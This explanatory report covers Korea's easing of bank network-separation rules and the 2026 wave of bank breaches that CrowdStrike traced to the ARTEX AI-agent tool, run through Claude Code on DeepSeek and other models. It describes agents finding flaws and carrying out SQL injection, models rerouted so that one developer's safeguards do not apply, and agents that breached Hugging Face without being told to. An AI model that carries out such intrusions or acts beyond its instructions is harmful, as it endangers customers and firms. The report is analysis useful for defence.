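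박 and 조 suggested that the regulators wanted to examine firms' security more closely because some of the exempted firms had been attacked. Shinhan and Hana, both in the June round, had lost customer data. At Woori, investigators had found an attempted attack but no leak at that point. Financial News later gave a simpler reason, that the authorities had to deal with the breaches first, and both explanations may be true.

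On 8 October, FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon told the National Assembly that the only way to stop AI was to use AI, and that the FSC was considering several ways to change the network separation rule in stages. On 5 November he announced a taskforce to replace the rule with an "AI-based security framework". *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the taskforce would include the National Intelligence Service, the science ministry, the financial regulators and outside experts, and would produce a plan by the end of March 2027. Firms that could manage the risks best would go first.

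Reports differ on how far the second round had got by then. Park wrote on 6 November that selection would begin soon, but Financial News reported the same day that the FSC had already chosen 13 firms and notified them. The Financial News report is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and names nine of the firms, including NH NongHyup Bank, the Industrial Bank of Korea, KB Kookmin Card and the payment company Kakao Pay.

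KB Kookmin Bank again did not receive an exemption, leaving it the only one of the five main banks without one. Some observers linked this to its September breach, but an industry official told Financial News that it was probably just a matter of order. The breach alone doesn't fully explain it, since Shinhan and Hana kept their exemptions after being attacked.

On 1 December the FSC announced that it would widen the exceptions and work towards fully lifting the restrictions for firms with advanced security, 도 reported. A public-private group led by the FSC's vice chairman was to start work that month, and one of its five teams would redesign the sector's security rules.

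The exemptions for the ten firms in the June round run out around June 2027, only about three months after the taskforce's plan is due. In September the FSC mentioned continuing the temporary scheme as one option. Unless it does that or lifts the rule in time, those firms will have to disconnect the tools after a year of use.

### Access to the models themselves

An exemption allows a bank to connect to a model, but the developer still decides whether the bank can use it. None of Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos Preview was Korean, and the FSS could not change that by issuing a letter.

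The letter gives GPT, Claude and Gemini as examples of AI services and requires a paid business version, so it suits models sold to ordinary business customers. 도 did not report which models the firms in the June round used, so the regulators' favourable review does not show that any Korean bank had access to Mythos.

Even a model that a bank can buy may refuse some security work, as commercial models did when Hugging Face investigated the break-in to its systems. A Korean bank could face the same refusals during an attack and would have little time to negotiate with a foreign supplier.

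Hugging Face solved its problem with an open-weight model. A Korean bank could do the same without an exemption, because it could run the model on its own machines inside the separated network and its code and logs would never leave. The best open models were only months behind closed ones in AISI's July comparison, and they may be good enough to find a missing access check on a website.

To run a model internally, a bank needs powerful computers and people who can maintain them, and staff must bring in each new version through a controlled transfer. Kim Sung-woong's advice about verification also applies, because a downloaded model comes with code that could contain flaws or malicious instructions. Large banks may manage this, but a savings bank with six security employees probably could not.

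### Would banks be safer without the rule?

The security case for easing the rules is strongest for source code. A model can read code far faster than a person can, and a bank can share it without giving the model's supplier any customer data.

The autumn breaches do not support abolishing network separation. An industry source quoted in *망 분리 완화 멈춰 선 韓금융권…해외는 감독체재 재정비* (손, 2026) said the breaches had led some firms to call for abolition because separation had failed to provide watertight security. But the attackers mainly targeted loan-agent services and staff support systems outside the core network, according to ETNews. Separation had never protected those systems from the internet. A senior financial official told 박 and 조 that the rule had little direct connection with the leaks.

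The breaches also do little to show that the rule stopped banks from defending themselves. Banks could test public websites from outside with a black-box tool, as Woori did. A better model would not have helped with a website that nobody thought to test, and Lee Ki-hyuk, a professor at Chung-Ang University, told ETNews that financial firms had failed to treat systems run by their partners as assets they needed to manage.

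Separation may have kept the attackers away from the most important financial data, as its supporters argue, but the breaches do not prove it. Thieves who could get names, incomes and loan limits from a weakly protected website may never have tried to reach the core network. Park also reported that the 40 incidents up to early November included the theft of at least 1 billion won, so some attackers took more than personal data.

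Hwang Suk-jin, the Dongguk University professor, warned that every new external connection gives hackers another way to break in. An intruder who steals an employee's login to an AI service could read the code the bank has uploaded and look for flaws in it. An intruder who breaks into the service's supplier might be able to reach many banks at once through its connections. Malware already inside the data centre could try to send stolen data out through the permitted connection, disguised as ordinary requests to the model.

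The conditions in the FSS's letter reduce these risks, and no account of the autumn breaches described here links them to an exempted AI service. But only ten firms had exemptions then, and they had been in place for about three months. That is too little experience to show that the connections would be safe across the whole sector.

Easing the rules also increases dependence on foreign companies. All six AI and security products named as examples in the letter come from American suppliers. If a supplier raised its prices, withdrew a product or suffered a failure, many Korean banks would be affected at once. 손 reports that the European Union deals with this risk by letting its authorities directly supervise the most important technology suppliers to financial firms. Under the Korean letter, each bank must instead check its supplier's certificates and contract terms itself.

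Beyond security, the FSC hopes that lifting the rule will lead firms to use AI in customer service, asset management and credit screening, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Authorities Permit Use of AI and SaaS for Security Purposes*. Those uses may benefit customers, but they need far more personal data than a search for flaws in code. Evidence that AI can review code quickly therefore does not justify opening the systems that hold customers' accounts to it.

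The usual proposed replacement for network separation is "zero trust", in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the bank's own network. Heo Se-kyung, a department head at the FSI, told a conference on 12 November that firms had to stop assuming that anyone inside the network could be trusted (이, 2026, *망분리 완화 앞둔 금융권…제로트러스트 전환·보안 투자 과제*). On the loan website, such a check would have stopped the leak that network separation could not, because it would have refused any agent's request for a record outside the list of that agent's own customers.

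A bank can add those checks without removing the separation around its core network. Jeon Sang-mi, a partner at PwC Consulting, advised firms at the same conference to plan their investments in stages of three to five years before separation ends completely. Hwang opposed scrapping the rule and suggested different levels of separation depending on how important the systems and data are. The evidence so far best fits Hwang's approach, because it supports letting an outside model read the loan website's code but gives no comparable reason to connect the systems that move customers' money.

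## What happened in the attacks of September and October 2026?

Between 30 September and 3 November 2026, 37 Korean financial firms reported 40 break-ins, which exposed about 473,000 records. The intruders got into most of the first seven firms through supporting systems that employees or loan agents use. By mid-November, nobody had confirmed that criminals had used the stolen data to take any customer's money.

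### The first week

On the afternoon of 30 September, Shinhan Bank confirmed that an outsider had got around the authentication check on a loan service and copied customers' data (윤, 2026, *신한은행 고객 2만5천 명 대출 관련 개인정보 외부 유출*). The bank apologised publicly the next day. It had blocked outside IP addresses, suspended the services involved and set up ways for customers to check whether the breach had exposed their data (Lee, 2026, *Shinhan Bank hit by data breach affecting 25,000 customers*).

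Also on 30 September, an intruder reached a server holding customer data at Yegaram Savings Bank, a much smaller lender. Yegaram apologised on its website on the afternoon of 2 October and estimated the loss at about 40,000 records, according to 뉴스토마토's *예가람저축은행, 해킹으로 4만건 개인정보 유출* (2026).

*Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported that KB Kookmin, Hana and BNK Busan also disclosed breaches on 2 October, and that regulators held an emergency meeting the same day. That afternoon, the finance company Hyundai Capital learned that someone using a foreign IP address had attacked a page for its home-loan agents. By 4 October, the number of affected firms had risen to seven with the addition of Welcome Savings Bank.

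Woori and NH NongHyup found signs of similar attempts but confirmed no leak. Woori began an emergency review when it heard about the attacks on Shinhan and KB Kookmin. Its staff blocked suspicious addresses and searched past access records for earlier attempts and missing data, according to 이 (2026), in *[은행 보안 구멍] 해킹 공격에 줄줄이 뚫려⋯최대 4만여명 개인정보 유출 [종합]*.

A finding of "no leak" so soon after an attack is provisional, because a bank can overlook part of a theft. KB Kookmin, for example, first counted 119 affected customers and later raised the number to 2,210. But eight weeks after the first disclosures, *Sh수협은행도 뚫렸다···고객 54명 개인정보 유출* (김, 2026) listed five banks with confirmed losses, and neither Woori nor NongHyup was among them.

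### What the first seven firms lost

The table combines 이's account with those of 최 and 서 (2026), in *[단독] 개보위, 신한은행·예가람저축은행 해킹 사건 '중요사건' 지정* and 전 (2026), in *5대 은행 이어 저축은행·캐피탈도 뚫렸다⋯금융권 덮친 '해킹 공포'*. Shinhan's exact figure comes from 최 and 서. The entry for Welcome Savings Bank is an inference from the totals.

| Firm | People or records affected | Data exposed | System entered |
|---|---|---|---|
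| Shinhan Bank | 25,727 customers | Names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits; also 66 resident registration numbers | Inquiry service for loan agents |
| Yegaram Savings Bank | About 40,000 customers (estimate) | Names, phone numbers and birth dates | Server holding customer data |
| KB Kookmin Bank | 119 customers, later raised to 2,210 | Names, phone numbers, addresses and encrypted registration numbers | Employees' mobile work-support system |
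| Hana Bank | 89 customers | Names, registration numbers, addresses, phone numbers and employers | Sales-support system |
| BNK Busan Bank | 11 contract developers | Names, phone numbers, email addresses and birth dates | Employees' mobile sales-support system |
| Hyundai Capital | 146 loan agents | Names, mobile numbers and registration numbers | Inquiry page for home-loan agents |
| Welcome Savings Bank | Probably about 2,200 corporate records | Corporate customers' information | Unclear |

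In the first counts, Shinhan and Yegaram accounted for more than 99% of the individuals affected, but the number of people affected does not fully measure the risk. BNK Busan lost the details of only 11 people, all contractors who wrote software for the bank. A criminal who wanted to get further into the bank might find it more useful to send one of them a convincing message than to have a thousand customers' phone numbers.

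### Why the totals differ

On 5 October, Park put the number of people affected at more than 67,000. A day later, Smalley reported at least 68,000 for what appear to be the same seven firms.

예 (2026), in *금융사 7곳 뚫렸다… 개인 6만6천명·법인 2200건 정보 유출 [금융권 전방위 해킹]*, reported that the breaches exposed data on about 66,000 individuals and 2,200 corporate records. The individuals affected at the six firms other than Welcome total almost exactly 66,000, and the accounts of those breaches mention no corporate data, so the corporate records probably came from Welcome.

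If so, both totals count companies as people, and rounding may explain the difference between them. The seven losses add up to 67,565 with Shinhan's rounded figure of 25,000, and to 68,292 with its exact figure of 25,727. These sums match the two published totals, but the explanation is a reconstruction.

Later totals are higher mainly because they cover more firms. The FSC counted 16 firms and about 100,000 records on 14 October. *'철옹성' 금융권 해킹 쇼크…은행·보험·증권 20곳 뚫렸다* (전, 2026) put the number of firms at 20 by 29 October. It described the breaches as reaching banks first, then savings banks and cryptocurrency firms, and finally insurers and investment firms.

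The newest official total, dated 5 November, covers incidents at 37 firms up to 3 November. *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검* (도, 2026) reported that these included four banks, five savings banks, five investment firms, three insurers, three cryptocurrency firms and ten electronic finance companies, a category that includes payment services.

The count of hacked firms nearly doubled in the last few days, but the number of attacks may not have. In mid-October, *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검* (도, 2026) reported that regulators were using the attackers' IP addresses to look for more victims. A break-in from the first week could therefore enter the count a month later.

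The first seven firms account for only about 15% of the 473,000 records, even with KB Kookmin's revised figure and assuming the others' figures did not change. The total counts records rather than people, so a customer of two firms could appear twice.

The breaches in this total may not all be the work of one attacker. In mid-October the authorities were still investigating whether they were connected. The campaign that the security company CrowdStrike traced to a single attacker ran only from late September to early October, according to Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*.

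Breaches continued after the official count closed:

- On 9 November the Financial Security Institute (FSI) had a breach of its own. An intruder is thought to have taken about 130 files relating to 48 firms from a system that supports assessments of their data protection. 이한얼 (2026), in *금융권·공공기관 해킹 피해 속출…개인정보 유출 '도미노'*, reported that the files contained employees' names and birth dates, but that the FSI had found no leak of customers' sensitive financial data or firms' security information.
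- On 24 November 이데일리's *또 뚫린 금융권…하나저축은행서 552명 개인정보 유출* (2026) reported the theft of 552 people's data from Hana Savings Bank, a sister company of Hana Bank.
- On 26 November Suhyup Bank confirmed that an intruder had viewed 54 customers' data, as 김 reported.

Even the 473,000 records amount to less than 2% of the number of users affected by either the Coupang or the Tving breach.

### How the intruders got in

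At Shinhan, KB Kookmin, Hana, BNK Busan and Hyundai Capital, the intruders went through systems built for employees or loan agents. These users often work away from the office, and an employee who visits a customer to arrange a loan has to open the customer's details on a phone or tablet. The bank therefore makes the system reachable from outside, which also lets intruders reach it.

Shinhan's service closely resembled the loan website in the earlier example. Coker described the system entered at one bank as an inquiry service that brokers use to track a loan's progress. The flaw may have been different, though, because Shinhan said the intruder had bypassed the authentication procedure, whereas authentication worked properly in the example.

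Investigators and experts also suspected that the attackers had reused stolen passwords. Park reported that one likely technique was credential stuffing, in which software tries usernames and passwords stolen from one service on many others. It works because people use the same password in several places. An attacker could therefore get into a loan agent's account with a password stolen from an online shop, even if the lender's own software had no flaw.

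Reused passwords do not fit Shinhan's description of the attack very well, because someone with a working password has no need to get around the login. They may have mattered more at other firms or at an earlier stage of the attack. On 2 October, 이 reported that nobody had yet established whether each breach involved the same method.

Yegaram, which lost the most records in the first week, does not clearly fit the pattern of employee and agent systems. It suspected that the intruder had used a flaw in an outside supplier's software, 전 reported on 3 October. Such a flaw is harder for a small lender to deal with. Yegaram switched off the service, but it would normally depend on the supplier for a repair. Other companies using the same product might have the same flaw.

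The November breach at Suhyup involved a page on the bank's public website where customers view and manage their information. According to 김, the intruder used identity numbers obtained beforehand. 김 did not report where the numbers came from, so it is unclear whether an earlier breach helped with this one.

None of these accounts describes an intruder entering a large bank's core network. Hyundai Capital said the attacker had not reached its internal systems or taken ordinary customers' data. The other firms' descriptions of the breached systems are consistent with Hwang Suk-jin's view that the attackers got in through weaker supporting networks.

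### What the intruders did not get

In early October FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon said there was no indication that the attackers had obtained data they could use directly for unauthorised payments. Ten days later the FSC added that it had found no leaked account or card numbers.

That second assurance no longer held by 5 November, when, according to 도, account numbers were among the items that firms had commonly lost. The FSC had still found no leak of account passwords or other data that raised concern about fraudulent payments, so its original statement remained true. A thief cannot normally empty an account with its number alone, but a caller who knows the number can impersonate the bank more convincingly.

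Some intruders did steal money directly. Small cryptocurrency exchanges, electronic finance companies and online lending platforms reported losing about 1 billion won, or roughly $740,000. It came mainly from accounts in which a company manages many customers' money together:

- hot wallets, which hold cryptocurrency and stay connected to the internet
- points that customers can spend
- deposits held by online lending platforms

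Individual users had reportedly not yet lost money in the attacks. The companies managed the funds, so the loss appeared first in their accounts. Customers could still lose money if a company couldn't replace what was missing, which may be harder for a small exchange than for a bank.

Park reported a fall in deposits at the large banks in the week after the first disclosures, despite the reassurance about payments.

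### Why incomes and loan limits help fraudsters

Hwang Sung-ho, Korea country manager at the security software company Nord Security, told Park that a phone number had limited value on its own. A criminal who also knows the person's income or potential loan limit has enough context for a convincing, personalised scam.

Suppose a Shinhan customer who earns 48 million won a year has just asked a loan agent how much they could borrow, and was told 60 million won. A caller who knows this can claim to be from the bank, quote both numbers and offer the same loan at a lower rate if the customer first pays a fee or transfers money to "repay" an existing debt. The customer has good reason to believe the caller, because they recently asked about a loan and may be expecting a lender to call.

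The loan limit also helps a fraudster choose whom to call. It shows roughly how much a victim could borrow, and some victims can be talked into borrowing money to hand over. A list of 25,000 people with their loan limits is therefore more useful to a fraudster than a much longer list of names and phone numbers.

This information also stays useful for a long time, because a bank cannot change a customer's birth date or income, whereas it can cancel a stolen card within minutes. Resident registration numbers are particularly sensitive for the same reason, although Shinhan lost only 66 of them.

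The authorities have not yet confirmed that any of this has happened. By 6 November, no one had reported a voice-phishing loss from the breaches (이, 2026, *금융권 해킹 2차 피해 아직 없어···특별대응기간, 연말까지 연장*). On 15 November, 이한얼 also reported no confirmed financial losses from phishing or account theft using the leaked data.

This is encouraging, but six weeks is a short time, and such fraud is hard to trace. Someone who loses money to a caller rarely knows where the caller got their details. After the Coupang and Tving breaches, callers could have got many Koreans' data from several places, so some cases may never be linked to the banks.

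CrowdStrike also found that the person behind the campaign it traced had looked for Korean Telegram groups in which to sell stolen information, Coker reported. A buyer could wait months before using the data.

Hwang Suk-jin told Lee that the autumn attacks might have been a first test to find weak points, and that larger attacks using the stolen information might follow. The 146 loan agents and 11 developers would be obvious people to approach in such an attack, because they may have legitimate access to lenders' systems.

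## How much of the attack did AI carry out, and who directed it?

In the first wave of attacks, AI agents probably did most of the technical work of finding flaws and breaking into services. A person gave them instructions and looked for somewhere to sell the data. The best evidence for this is a set of files the attacker left exposed on the internet, but the files are much weaker evidence of who the attacker was. The Korean police do not appear to have announced a suspect by early December.

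### The files on the attacker's servers

CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). According to Coker, its researchers linked the campaign's attacks to a single IP address. The server at that address ran ARTEX and had an open directory, a folder that anyone on the internet could read. The folder contained a document for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with instructions in Chinese on how a model should carry out a penetration test.

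The document also contained a second address, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike believes belonged to the attacker's main server. Open directories there held ARTEX settings, Claude Code's session histories and its memory files, which carry notes from one session to the next.

The session histories are stronger evidence than a bank's own logs because they record what the user asked for. The targets in the attacker's records also overlapped with the firms named as victims in earlier news stories. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which summarises a story from the security news site BleepingComputer, reports that this overlap allowed the files to be linked to the breaches with high confidence.

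Officials suspected ARTEX before CrowdStrike published, but on thinner public evidence. A server involved in the attacks had a web page whose title included a Chinese phrase associated with the tool. The title suggests that someone installed ARTEX on that server, but it does not show that ARTEX broke into a bank. At that point, neither Shinhan nor the financial authorities had confirmed its use in the Shinhan breach. On 6 October, President Lee Jae Myung said only that there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks, as Smalley reported.

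CrowdStrike's evidence has limits too. The company sells protection against such attacks, and almost everything publicly known about the files comes from its work. The evidence covers only one campaign, and CrowdStrike said the number of victims was still unconfirmed. The findings therefore do not show whether AI played a part in all 40 incidents that firms reported by early November.

### Which models did the work

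A Chinese security engineer published ARTEX on GitHub in 2026. The tool has no language model of its own, so users connect it to one such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, which does the reasoning while ARTEX carries out the testing. The project's page carried instructions to use the tool only for private study and local checks, and not to test live websites, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story.

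In the Korean campaign, ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and the American model Grok 4.6 in additional Claude Code sessions. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably accessed DeepSeek through a reseller, so DeepSeek may have no record of who the customer was.

The use of Claude Code does not show that a Claude model did the work, although news headlines gave Claude a prominent role. Claude Code is a program on the user's computer that sends the user's request to a model, runs the commands the model returns, and sends back the results. It normally uses Anthropic's models, but a user can change its settings to send requests to another company's model, such as GLM-5.3 or Grok 4.6, which then generates the commands that Claude Code runs.

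Other attackers have used the same arrangement. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a campaign against government systems and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan in which a DeepSeek model did the reasoning and Claude Code ran the commands.

Claude may still have taken part in the Korean attacks. Reuters listed it among the models that CrowdStrike said the attacker had used, and said the attacker asked "Claude" for advice. But people often use that name for the program as well as the model, and Bot Mutiny points out that BleepingComputer's story does not identify the model behind the remaining sessions. Anthropic could probably clear this up from its own records, but it did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

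A developer can refuse harmful requests or close a customer's account only if the requests reach its model. If the attacker used Claude Code with GLM-5.3, the safeguards in Anthropic's models could not have stopped the attack.

The models CrowdStrike named were not the ones that had alarmed the banks in the spring and summer. "Flash" usually marks the faster, cheaper version of a model, and ARTEX needed nothing stronger for most of its work. The Korean attacks therefore suggest that an attacker could already do damage without Mythos or an unreleased OpenAI model, but they are poor evidence of what those models could do to a bank.

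### What the agents did and what a person did

Press accounts of CrowdStrike's report allow a rough division of the work.

| Task | Who did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing Korean financial firms | Probably the person | CrowdStrike calls the campaign targeted, and no account describes agents picking the victims |
| Writing the instructions | The person, perhaps with AI help | The Chinese-language document on how to carry out a test |
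| Finding flaws and breaking into services | Mostly ARTEX | CrowdStrike's account of how the attacker used the tool |
| Copying the data | Unclear | The accounts do not say who or what carried out this step |
| Looking for buyers | The person, with advice from AI | Requests in the Claude Code sessions |

Adam Meyers, who heads the CrowdStrike team that investigated the attacks, attributed the break-ins mostly to AI. When a reporter asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, Meyers answered "All of it" (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). AI tools found weaknesses in websites and carried out SQL injection, work that used to require specialist knowledge.

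SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. Suppose the loan website has a box where an agent types a customer's name, and the site puts that name into an instruction such as "find the record for this customer". If the site does not check the text, an intruder can type SQL instead of a name and change the instruction to "find every record". Meyers did not say which firms had this flaw.

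SQL injection is one of the best-known attacks on websites, and free programs have automated much of it for years, so an attacker did not strictly need an AI agent. But someone using these programs still has to find a promising page, choose the right options and interpret the results. An agent can do all three, which is probably what Meyers meant by saying that AI had supplied the skills.

When Meyers said "all of it", he was describing which abilities the attacker got from AI, not claiming that AI had run the campaign without a person. On a call with reporters on 8 October, he described the case as a human adversary using AI agents, and said AI had let one person attack many targets in a very short time.

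The claim that the attacker was unskilled is plausible but less certain than the claim about the tools. The attacker was careless to leave the session histories in public folders, but an established espionage group later made the same mistake with ARTEX, so exposed files do not prove that their owner is a beginner.

### Does "autonomous" fit?

The attacks that CrowdStrike investigated probably count as autonomous AI hacking, because ARTEX did most of the work of finding and exploiting a flaw once the person had picked a target.

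In Korea, a person wanted the data and set up software to get it, so the label "autonomous" does not fit if it suggests that nobody was in charge. By contrast, no one had told the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July to attack another company. Reuters mentions a similar case in Australia, where the government said an OpenAI agent had breached a health statistics portal in June.

It is still unclear how closely that person supervised the agents. The session histories could help show this, because an investigator could count the actions the agents took between human messages, but the press accounts give no such count. They also don't report how many websites the agents tried without success, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how reliable the agents were.

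### Could people have done it as quickly?

Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University's Graduate School of Information Security, inferred from the speed of the attacks that the hackers had used AI. Lim said that human hackers would have found it difficult to attack so much of the financial sector within days, and would have needed "weeks, if not months" (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*).

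The estimate is reasonable for one person. At one or two weeks per penetration test, a single tester would need seven to 14 weeks to test seven firms in turn. But seven testers working at the same time could finish in one or two weeks. An intruder can also stop after finding one way in, whereas a tester has to keep looking. The police had not ruled out an organised group, so the number of victims alone could not show that AI was involved.

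The reported dates may also make the attacks look faster than they were. Seven firms had reported breaches by 5 October, five days after the first ones came to light. Those are the dates when firms discovered or announced a breach, and one bank's announcement prompts others to check their logs, as happened at Woori. CrowdStrike's dates suggest the intrusions did happen close together, but the attacker could have spent weeks beforehand looking for weak websites unnoticed.

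Great speed shows that a machine sent the requests, but it does not show whether an AI agent or a simple script was running. Ordinary software can quickly try stolen passwords on hundreds of websites without any AI.

Lim's conclusion was still right, because other evidence in CrowdStrike's files confirmed the use of AI. Speed would be better evidence if investigators published how fast the attacker issued commands to the Korean systems, as they have for other users of ARTEX. Huntress saw more than 270 commands an hour in its cases. In an espionage campaign in October, agents ran more than 1,500 an hour, over 37 times as fast as a human operator, according to bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026). That comparison assumes a person issues about 40 commands an hour.

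### Who was behind the attacks?

CrowdStrike did not link the campaign to any known hacking group. It concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money. In intelligence work, "moderate confidence" usually means a conclusion is plausible and has credible support, but lacks the corroboration to be firm.

The company inferred that the attacker speaks Chinese from the use of ARTEX and Chinese-language prompts. Anyone could download ARTEX, and versions in English and Korean exist. Lim warned against blaming China because of the tool, noting that people anywhere can download and modify Chinese AI models. The prompts are better evidence because people usually write to a chatbot in a language they know well, although an attacker could also copy someone else's instructions or translate their own to mislead investigators. Even a Chinese speaker may live outside China,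 and nothing CrowdStrike reported ties the attacker to the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry said that it was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking.

The evidence of a financial motive is that the attacker asked where criminals sell Korean data and which Telegram groups trade in it. But Bot Mutiny reports that the records also suggest the attacker had no specific plan for making money from the data. The questions fit someone who stole the data first and then wondered what to do with it, since a professional thief would more likely have known the market before breaking in.

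A CV that the user requested is one of the least reliable clues to who directed the attack. In one session, the user asked for a security researcher's CV and gave their age as 26 and their home as Guangdong province in southern China. Lee reported that the same user had earlier entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make them 19. The user may have invented the whole CV, or may be a 19-year-old who wanted to look more experienced. When Reuters called a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter.

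News coverage of this clue became more confident without new evidence. An early version of the Reuters story, AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), reported that the suspect "may be" a 26-year-old in China. Claims Journal's version the next day changed this to "likely". *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike thought the personal details probably belonged to the attacker but could not firmly establish the link. The details give the police a lead to check but are not enough to identify anyone.

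The IP addresses do not settle the question either. On 8 October, the police said they had found 28 addresses connected with the attacks, most of which the attacker had used to hide the real source. Financial authorities had counted 33 two days earlier. Someone in any country can rent a server in Hong Kong and send an attack through it, so the police warned that an address alone cannot show where an attacker is.

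The police opened a formal investigation on 6 October, covering seven financial firms. Two days later they were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group. At the end of the month Lim again advised against drawing conclusions about who was responsible, and said that AI agents could evade conventional investigative techniques (Lee, 2026, *Fines won't fix problem*). No arrest or charge appears to have been made public by early December. If the attacker does live in Guangdong, the Korean police would need help from the Chinese authorities to make an arrest.

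### What happened to ARTEX afterwards

ARTEX's developer withdrew the tool on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report. They cited misuse of the tool and said there would be no more updates, public versions or support, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The statement did not explicitly mention the Korean banks. The developer said the project was meant to help organisations test their own security, opposed any illegal use and accepted no responsibility for it. The GitHub page then disappeared.

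The decision came too late to have much effect, because people who had already downloaded copies can keep running them, connect them to newer models, and publish their own variants. Researchers later found dozens of clones and thousands of ARTEX control panels online.

Nine days after the withdrawal, a far more experienced attacker was using the tool. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (CrowdStrike, 2026), published on 29 October, attributes a spying campaign to a group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA and links to China. The group, active since 2021, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 US organisations, some of them in finance.

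CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine organisations and kept working inside them, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). That is fewer than 5% of the targets, though some intrusions may have gone unnoticed. At least 12 other organisations faced attempts to guess passwords or find login details. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor BleepingComputer's story cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

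The division of labour in this campaign is much clearer than in the Korean one, because CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work. Some agents planned and others carried out the plans. A human operator told them what to target and stepped in to steer them. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a person directing a hierarchy of agents, which shared what they had learned and tried another route when blocked.

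The operator could not have checked everything the agents did. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes), or roughly a billion words. Much of it was probably repetition, since an agent usually rereads its earlier work at each step. But even if nine-tenths was repetition, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 290 days to read the rest.

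CrowdStrike has not connected VAPOR PANDA with the Korean breaches. The group sought access to governments and strategic industries, while the attacker in Korea took customer data and asked where to sell it. Their shared use of ARTEX is not evidence of a connection, because Microsoft counted six hacking groups that had used the tool, and anyone with a copy could use it.

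## Did the defences adopted by July make a difference?

Nobody has shown that the AI tools Korean banks had adopted by July stopped an attack or failed to stop one. Among the five large banks, the losses are not correlated with the use of AI. The head of the FSS gave ordinary reasons why two of the banks had confirmed no leak. At the others, the intruders got in through supporting systems, which banks had generally guarded and checked less than their main services.

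### Comparing the five banks

| Bank | AI in security by July | Result in the autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Woori | Xint, in use since May | Attempted attack, no confirmed leak |
| Shinhan | Penetration tests with generative AI since June | Lost data on about 25,000 customers |
| Hana | Framework in phased rollout | Lost data on 89 customers |
| KB Kookmin | Inspection system still being built | Lost data on 2,210 customers |
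| NH NongHyup | None announced | Attempted attack, no confirmed leak |

Woori's good result is only weak evidence that Xint worked. Shinhan had also used AI in its tests, yet it lost far more data than any other large bank. NongHyup confirmed no leak, although the FSS counts it among the special-purpose banks, none of which had run a test with an AI agent by the end of August.

Five banks are too few to separate a tool's effect from luck. If chance alone had decided which two of the five lost no data, Woori would have had a 40% chance of being one of them. The comparison also depends on which banks count as using AI. One of the two banks already testing with AI lost data, compared with two of the other three, which seems to favour AI slightly. But if Hana's unfinished framework counts as an AI defence, two of the three banks with AI lost data, compared with one of the two without it.

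The banks may also have faced different attacks. No published account compares how many requests each bank received or how long the attacker kept trying. An attacker with dozens of firms to choose from may give up on one after a few failed requests, so a bank can escape because its defence is strong or because another bank is easier to break into. Woori's emergency review, which it began after hearing about the attacks on Shinhan and KB Kookmin, may also have helped.

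Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, said in iNews24's *AI 파고든 금융권 '약한 고리'* (2026) that the firms that had found breaches might have done so because their systems were relatively good, while firms with poor monitoring might not know they were under attack. There is no sign that this happened at Woori or NongHyup, but the possibility is a reason not to rank banks by the losses they report.

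The biggest gap in the evidence is that no public account shows whether any bank had tested the systems that leaked. Shinhan's AI tests failed if they covered its service for loan agents and missed the flaw, but if they never covered that service, the breach is not evidence of how well they work. Similarly, Xint may have found a flaw in the Woori system that the attacker later tried, in time for Woori to repair it, or it may never have examined that system.

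### Why Woori and NongHyup may have escaped

On 19 October, ruling-party lawmaker Han Min-soo asked FSS governor Lee Chan-jin why Woori and NongHyup had confirmed no leak when three other large banks had. Lee answered that the two banks had been faithful to the basics (임, 2026, *이찬진 "금융권 외부 노출 시스템 전수조사 다시 지시"*). Lee pointed to Woori's multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, and to NongHyup's few routes in from outside. Neither Lee nor Han mentioned Xint or any other AI tool in the reported exchange.

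Han reported the banks' own explanations. Woori's was that its system relies on designated tablets or smartphones. On the loan website, an intruder with a stolen password but an unregistered computer would not get past the login page to the web address containing the customer's number. This protection works only if every page enforces it. It also would not stop a dishonest loan agent with a registered tablet from changing the customer's number from 5001 to 5002.

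NongHyup said it had no separate external system for loan agents. Without one, there is no loan-agent website for an AI agent to break into, however good its model. The bank presumably gives up some convenience, since loan agents elsewhere can look up an application while visiting a customer.

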